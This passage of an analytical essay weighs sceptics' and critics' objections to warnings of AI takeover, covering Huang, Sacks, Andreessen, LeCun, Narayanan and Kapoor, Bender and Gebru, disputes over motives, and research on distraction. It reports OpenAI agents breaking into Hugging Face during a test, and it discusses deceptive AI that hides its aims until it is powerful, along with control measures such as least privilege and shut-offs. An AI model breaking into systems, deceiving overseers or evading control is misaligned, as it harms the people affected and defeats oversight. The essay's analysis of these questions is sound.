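| Progress is gradual | A sudden seizure without warning | A slow loss of control |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | An intelligence explosion | AI that overtakes people over decades |
| The brain is too complex | Human-level AI by 2045 | Human-level AI later |
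| People misjudge technology | Confidence in dramatic forecasts | Takeover at an unpredictable time |

Only the arguments about drives and built-in limits address whether a highly capable machine would take control. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves allow that a singularity "might one day occur". Chollet expected civilisation to eventually create AI more intelligent than a single human. Brooks said he would like AGI to exist, but in 2017 he saw no good evidence that anyone knew how to build it. LeCun comes closest to rejecting the takeover scenario altogether, because he thinks that today's machines are too limited and that people can control better ones.

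### Who has changed their mind

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed a 2015 open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, called the letter neither alarmist nor reactionary. Hinton and Bengio have since become much more worried, while LeCun's view is essentially the same as in 2019. In Seoul, he exempted mathematics and software from his criticism of current AI, but did not treat AI's successes in those fields as a reason to fear it.

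Chollet has refined his position. He still doubts that LLMs will become truly intelligent but thinks other approaches might, according to Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. Ng remained publicly unconvinced in 2023, after Hinton's warning. In early 2025, Brooks denied that AI was about to replace scientists, doctors or programmers, in remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Allen died in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

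Opinion in the field has changed more than these individuals' views have. When Markoff (2016) wrote about the subject for the New York Times, most AI researchers still dismissed an intelligence explosion. Ten years later, Hinton and Bengio were among those who thought AI was getting close to one. Their changes of mind deserve some weight, especially Hinton's, because he had good reason to be proud of the technology and little to gain by disowning it. But LeCun helped to develop the same methods and has seen the same results, so expertise alone does not explain their disagreement.

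## Executives and investors who reject the warnings, and the dispute over motives

Jensen Huang is the best-known business leader to reject the warnings. He also has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone, because his company, Nvidia, makes the chips behind most advanced AI. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he responds to Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning by saying there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world.

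Marc Andreessen, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, also reject the warnings. They seldom use technical arguments like LeCun's. They dispute the forecasts and the case for slowing down, and some distrust the people who make that case.

### Whether the forecasts are scientific

Huang told CBS that the predictions were "not grounded in science". A few days later the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his reply: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN in August that such figures amount to a "wild guess".

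But Huang's 0% is also a forecast. If nobody can calculate the risk, the evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of 0% any better than one of 10%. The date he chose, 2030, makes his estimate easier to defend, but someone could accept it and still consider the danger by 2050 serious.

Huang also told Klein that the pessimists' track record is "horrible". The entrepreneur Stephen Messer offers an example in *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026). Experts spent a decade predicting mass unemployment, yet the American rate stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026, and radiologists, who were expected to lose their jobs first, are overwhelmed with work. Messer claims that in late 2023, after the jobs prediction had failed, the same people switched to predicting extinction. The dates do not fit, because Musk and Altman had warned about superhuman AI more than eight years earlier.

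Zuckerberg rejected the warnings before ChatGPT existed. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg argues against Elon Musk's view of artificial intelligence again* (2017) recounts a live broadcast in which he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" pretty irresponsible. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. By September 2026 Zuckerberg had become more careful. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he urged companies to spend most of their computing power on products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. He presented this as a safety measure, which suggests he does not consider self-improving AI a fantasy.

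Sacks concedes even more, accepting that people could lose control of a machine. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him from May 2025, when he called a superintelligence beyond human control one of several "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. It also quotes his biggest worry, that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how urgent the danger is and what to do about it.

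### The price of fear and delay

Huang believes the warnings do harm. He told Klein that young people might stay away from college because they expect AI to take the jobs. Some may well do so, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and the harm they do should be weighed against the harm silence would do if the danger were real.

Andreessen objects to slowing AI down. He wrote his 7,000-word essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in 2023 because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote*. In a manifesto that October, he added that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei accepts the premise, and mentions in his September essay that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

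The size of the risk determines whether a delay would prevent more deaths than it causes. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million lives on average. If the risk is zero, as Huang says, delay can only lead to more deaths. Andreessen's point about lost lives is therefore an argument against delay only for someone who already thinks that the risk is tiny or that delay would not reduce it.

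Andreessen most fears that China will win "global AI dominance", according to the excerpts in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*. Sacks predicted in August 2026 that China would win if the United States adopted the federal testing of new models that Amodei and Hassabis favour. He called the plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

How much a slowdown would help China depends on the size of the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve later ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed and the Americans made no progress during the wait, it would use up between a sixth and a half of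 the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because other research could continue, but it would recur with every major model.

Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. Huang objects to such bans and told CBS that every chip company should "serve the world". This makes him an awkward ally for sceptics who fear a Chinese victory. If the argument for takeover is right, it would matter little which country built the machine that nobody could control.

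### Whether existing law is enough

Huang told CBS that the laws on product liability and hacking are sufficient and that the authorities should apply them first. He regards safety as an engineering problem. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argues that people can control AI systems because people build them, an inference that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

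Zuckerberg adds that customers will avoid AI agents that ignore instructions. He points out that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and did not ask any rival to do the same.

These incentives should work for ordinary accidents, because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but they work much less well for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and that the law compensates victims only after the harm. If a company worth $1.5 trillion might cause $10 trillion of damage, its owners have no financial reason to care about the last $8.5 trillion. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

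The break-in at Hugging Face also exposes a gap in the law. OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test, so no customer had bought a faulty product. American hacking law mainly punishes intentional access, and a court would have to decide whose intention counted when software chose the target. Courts can adapt old laws to new cases, but this usually takes years.

### What each side says the other wants

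Huang could not see why people who build AI would frighten the public about it. "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons," he said in the CBS interview, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He said he did not know their motives, but suggested that the companies were asking for relief from existing laws.

Most critics suspect regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs a large company and a small one roughly the same, whereas liability grows with what a product does. If complying with new rules cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. The article cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years and never approved a new major carrier.

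In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. Two years later, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for the same purpose. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his reply to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, because they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He said that if they refused to do so without their preferred regulations, he would treat the proposal as another attempt at regulatory capture.

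Andreessen's 2023 essay makes a subtler argument about motives, borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. American Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold alcohol illegally. On this view, sincere believers argue for AI regulation and large companies profit from it. Andreessen wants those companies to build as fast as they can, but not to be given a government-protected cartel. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) recounts his description of meetings at which Biden administration officials told him that AI would be a matter for two or three big companies. This is his own paraphrase of private conversations. Even if it is accurate, it shows what the officials wanted but not whether any company had asked for it.

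Other critics link the warnings to the stock market. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes the two companies presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox's *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026). A frightening warning might help such a sale by making the product sound powerful, and a promise of caution might then reassure nervous investors.

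Forlini reports that LeCun has also called Amodei "deluded". A deluded man believes what he says, so this accusation is incompatible with the claim that Amodei is inventing the danger. He could still be likely to profit from a sincere mistake.

The sceptics also have large financial stakes. Demand for AI chips has raised Nvidia's market value to $5.3 trillion. When CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the industry releasing safe products. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which heavy regulation could hurt. LeCun's company raised a billion dollars in March for an alternative to LLMs, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he could attract more money if investment in LLMs collapsed. He published his views on takeover before the company existed, but he was working for Facebook at the time.

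Sacks has faced questions too. tportal's Croatian article *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that while he was advising the White House, his investment firm backed a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors. The announcement of the investment mentioned his government post. Sacks maintains that he and the firm had sold most of their AI holdings.

### Comparing the motives with what people did

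If these motives explained what people say about AI, they should also show in what people do.

| Suspected motive | Conduct it would predict |
|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Support for rules that burden small rivals; opposition to rules for the largest companies |
| A higher share price | Warnings that start shortly before a share sale and fade after it |
| Relief from liability | Requests for legal protection in return for following safety rules |
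| Selling chips | Opposition to slowdowns and to export limits |
| Fast deployment | Opposition to anything that delays a product |

The warnings began much too early for a share sale in 2026 to explain them. Altman and Musk issued theirs before they founded OpenAI. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Even The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which accuses him of trying to build a cartel, acknowledges that he asked the Senate for regulation in 2023.

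Amodei continued to speak out after the sale, publishing his second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after he visited the Nasdaq exchange for the company's debut. This is weaker evidence against a financial motive than it seems, because founders usually still own many shares after a company goes public. The essay was about slowing AI down, but it could evidently advertise AI as well. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, notes that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it was published. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) connects with a passage about Claude helping Anthropic to replace software it used to buy.

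Anthropic's record on legislation fits poorly with the simple theory of regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to crush small rivals. In 2025 it was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California law that requires developers to disclose more and protects whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that spare start-ups. Amodei's November proposals likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier.

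The record better fits a milder suspicion that Anthropic wants real rules but also wants to write them. In 2024 it opposed an earlier Californian bill, though Amodei later told the governor that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. The federal draft that Wiblin examined would make it hard for the government to halt a model's training. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that when rules cover the few firms with large legal teams, those firms can shape the rules and keep others from joining them. Congressman Greg Casar, by contrast, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes experts who think Amodei's proposals would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

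OpenAI has been less consistent. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* recounts that in September 2026 the company called for mandatory national rules and, on the same day, dropped its opposition to four Californian bills. The Hugging Face break-in could have convinced OpenAI that rules were needed, but it also put the company under political pressure.

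Huang's charge about liability no longer fits Anthropic. When he and Sacks made it in September, Amodei's first essay had not mentioned product liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages from the second essay in which Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability and denies that obeying a new AI law should shield a company from lawsuits. The critics may have prompted this, and the text of a bill would be better evidence than an essay. Still, a company seeking relief from liability would probably not want its chief executive on record against it.

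Delays are better evidence of a company's motives than statements are, because delays cost money. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than a hundred others are due to follow. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants Congress to require at least 60 days. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had paused training of its most advanced models.

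These are modest sacrifices for people who fear extinction. In November, the month it was supposed to begin training its next frontier model, Anthropic released two new ones and then put further general releases on hold. It has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that, so a long pause would be ruinously expensive. Semafor reported that in February the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Google has done even less to match its words. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

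The companies that warn about AI do not stand out for how much they spend on lobbying. Anthropic spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but OpenAI, Meta and Google each spent more. By then, technology companies had put over $100 million into political funds that favour light regulation of AI. The largest fund's backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

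The same test gives less clear results for the sceptics. Huang's opposition to both slowdowns and export limits could reflect a wish to sell chips or a sincere belief in open markets. He does not always argue for his own financial interest, and told CBS that he would gladly pay about $8 billion under a proposed Californian tax on billionaires. Zuckerberg delayed Muse and supports outside evaluators, which suggests that he does not want to release everything at once, though he still opposes an agreement that would bind Meta to its rivals' timetable.

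### When a motive should lower trust

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. The paper is right that the two are compatible. A smoke alarm salesman can be right that a house is on fire, and Huang's income from chips does not make him wrong about 2030. Anyone can examine an argument about instrumental convergence or the limits of liability law without knowing who paid the person who made it.

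Motives matter here because outsiders have to take a company's word about an unreleased model. They cannot inspect it themselves, as Sacks admitted when he told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Outsiders can assess a warning by asking how much more likely a company would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an unreleased model is seriously dangerous. If its maker would warn 90% of the time when such a danger exists and 30% of the time when it does not, a warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the maker would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings attract investors, the listener should stay at 10%. She should not lower her estimate, because a strong motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety.

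The same reasoning applies to Huang. If he would dismiss the danger whether or not it existed, his dismissal should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

People who speak against their own interest deserve more weight because their sacrifice proves they are sincere, though sincere people are often mistaken. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Suppose an employee in his position would leave that early 20% of the time when the danger is real and 2% of the time when it is not. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should then raise that estimate to about 53%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the employee is in a good position to judge the danger.

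Several warnings from people with ties to one another are also weaker evidence than the same number from people with no ties. Townhall points out that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to groups financed through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. This does not show that anyone was paid for an opinion, since donors mostly support people who already agree with them.

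An inspector with full access and no stake would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. Critics doubt that the evaluators Amodei has in mind meet that description. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative traces some of its funding to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Companies also pay their auditors, most of whom are honest, but investors have lost fortunes because of those who were not. Under Amodei's November proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. That would answer much of the objection if the government, not the company, chose and paid the testers.

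## Critics who think AGI is the wrong thing to discuss

Amodei and Huang disagree about the danger of AI, but both treat the powers of future machines as the main question. Some critics think this is a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather study how society adopts AI, as it once adopted electricity. Others, including Emily Bender, think the idea of AGI has little scientific content and makes the AI industry look more important than it is.

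### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, and that it will probably transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

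"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method (such as the LLM), building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is often slow because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

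Safety concerns further slow the development and use of AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless to a doctor who does not yet suspect it. Self-driving cars improve through repeated practice, much as DeepMind's game-playing programs do, but the cars needed over two decades instead of a few hours because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

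The argument works well for hospitals and factories, but less well for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they build it. Amodei says this is already speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the pace of invention matters little, because most risk comes from deploying AI, not developing it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because it happened during an internal test.

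Criminals do not have to wait for slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor grant in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). The paper is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers make it an abnormal technology.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a confused idea. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. If AI is another tool, a machine's abilities should be compared with those of people who also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will do much better than such people, except at tasks like chess,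 where speed is decisive.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a takeover requires capable AI to acquire power and then escape human control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a sufficiently capable machine to get power, so they worry most about its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop it from getting power. They recommend audits, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", a security rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. For instance, an AI agent that books a company's flights should not be able to read the payroll or change its own permissions.

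They expect companies to keep such controls because badly controlled AI is bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The same commercial pressure should eliminate machines like the imaginary paperclip maker. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would be switched off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

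A deceptive machine might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look for deception. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could defeat these checks. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a machine can ever be that much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

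Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a serious obstacle to human control. If a person has to approve every decision, either the person starts approving decisions without checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues predict much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that monitoring costs less than approving every decision, and that regulators can make companies pay for poor safety.

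This has worked for cars and aircraft, because investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it worked badly for social media, where the harm is hard to attribute to a product. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be just as hard to attribute. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to stop waiting for human approval.

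"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The paper would not count an AI that talked people into donating a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly. That exclusion is fair, but it makes the second prediction less relevant to takeover, because a machine could recruit helpers by paying them well.

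### Resilience and its price

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI in a few hands, so they want governments to build what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay security experts to find weaknesses in hospital and power grid software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder for terrorists to obtain a dangerous virus. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

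They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and that openly available models are at most months behind the best. Restrictions would also concentrate the technology in a few companies, so one flaw or leak could do more damage. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

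Some measures could reduce one danger but increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing powerful models openly might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, provided that governments are ready to change policy. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so a policy change might come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to fund the work. Restricting a handful of companies looks easier to officials who want quick results. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking, but Thompson could reasonably ask what should happen if dangerous AI arrives first.

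### What the extinction forecasters know

After the developers' warnings of September 2026, many people argued about whether the chance of extinction was 1%, 10% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised such estimates, often called p(doom), in a 2024 essay, which they republished in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that these estimates serve mainly to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

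Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people forecasting extinction by AI have neither a record of similar events, as insurers do, nor an exact model of the kind that gives the odds in poker. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think governments should ask for it too when given AI forecasts, because a democracy that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They do not accuse the forecasters of dishonesty, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

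The spread in estimates of the risk from AI supports these critics. The Irish Times cites nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A larger group, which included people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain an eightyfold gap. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but she takes the disagreement as a sign that nobody knows.

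Other critics ask whether AI developers understand the events they predict. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon could report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but says some of Coxon's claims were outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it happening.

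In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen suggests that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares thinks the AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because one misplaced piece can ruin the whole. Larsen and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would work out the instructions. None of the three can know from his training what such a machine could do.

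Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 meets that standard because it could be proved wrong in 2031, but a claim that AI could do so at some point does not. Forecasters could make their claims more credible by predicting earlier signs, such as a date by which an AI system will run a laboratory without help.

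Critics who reject probability estimates still have to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. In the meantime, they recommend policies that would be dangerous if a superintelligence were likely to appear soon, so they must have roughly judged how likely that is, even though they decline to give a number.

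### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Larsen works at the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and progress becomes explosive. Narayanan and Kapoor later tried to explain why they and the *AI 2027* team find so little middle ground. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they think the two groups start from different assumptions about how technology affects society.

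Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in his essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he addresses a similar objection from Pinker, a psychologist who denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He says his argument doesn't depend on anything more philosophical than that.

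This shows that the word "intelligent" has a use, but it does not rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's capabilities to keep growing and dispute only that the machines will gain the power to escape control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if this is true, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

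### AGI as a story the industry tells

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and attacks the idea of AGI itself. He writes that when he asks whether AGI would include empathy, its supporters say that doesn't count. That leaves a collection of abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell, which Ball considers scientifically meaningless as a description of human intelligence. He contrasts AGI with DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which does one thing, predicting the shapes of proteins, and does it extremely well.

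Ball also objects to the authority that journalists grant AI developers. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of extinction above 10%, the presenter's only response was "Wow". Bender complains that reporters treat the industry's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom as experts, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop this criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for many different kinds of automation. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both advertise the technology by exaggerating what it can do.

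In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The name stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope to enhance or surpass the human species, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres find the roots of this thinking in twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that engineers cannot test an AGI properly, because a machine meant to do everything has no defined use to test it for.

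Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes at length from a *Noema* essay by James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork. He thinks predicting superintelligence helps bring it about, because investors put money into AGI when it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to hold back their own companies. In his view, this leaves fewer resources for other kinds of AI, such as small, locally run systems that support health care and farming in poorer countries. He also argues that once people believe AGI is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

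### Whether the origins of a belief count against it

A belief can have disreputable origins, or resemble prophecy, and still be true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but their eugenics does not make the correlation coefficient less useful. Likewise, the history of transhumanism does not show that any premise of the takeover argument is false.

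The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. Some transhumanists hope to build AGI as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants to stop it. He does not consider AGI inevitable, so O'Sullivan's criticism does not apply to him. Long before effective altruism existed, Turing expected machines to take control, and many of the AI researchers who now report a substantial risk probably belong to none of these movements.

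Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about values. Someone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of trillions of future people relies on a moral theory that most voters have never considered, and knowing where the argument comes from helps voters notice this. But a person can argue for slowing AI down without that theory, by pointing only to the people alive today, who would also die if humanity went extinct.

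Ball's complaint about definitions is a good reason to distrust announcements that AGI has arrived. It weakens the takeover argument less, because that argument does not depend on the term. Carlsmith's version refers only to particular abilities such as hacking, and investigators did not need a theory of general intelligence to establish that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Benthall (2026) explains in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that vagueness is a bigger problem for predictions of extinction. One common method treats a risk as the product of a hazard, the exposure (what could be lost) and the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. For a flood, an engineer can estimate how high the river will rise, which houses it would reach and how well they would resist the water. For extinction by AI, the exposure is clear because it includes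 everyone. But the hazard is just "AI", which could mean anything from a chatbot to an imaginary superintelligence, and nobody can say how vulnerable people are to a hazard that hasn't been defined.

### The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Many of these critics also believe that the discussion is harmful because it draws attention away from damage that AI already causes. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) made this point before ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that executives warned of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

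Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the claim that talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms. Such talk is supposed to attract investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies turn attention to the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. Each of these effects would then have to reduce efforts to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and may also explain the growing fear. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

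Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

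Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings changed.

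| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
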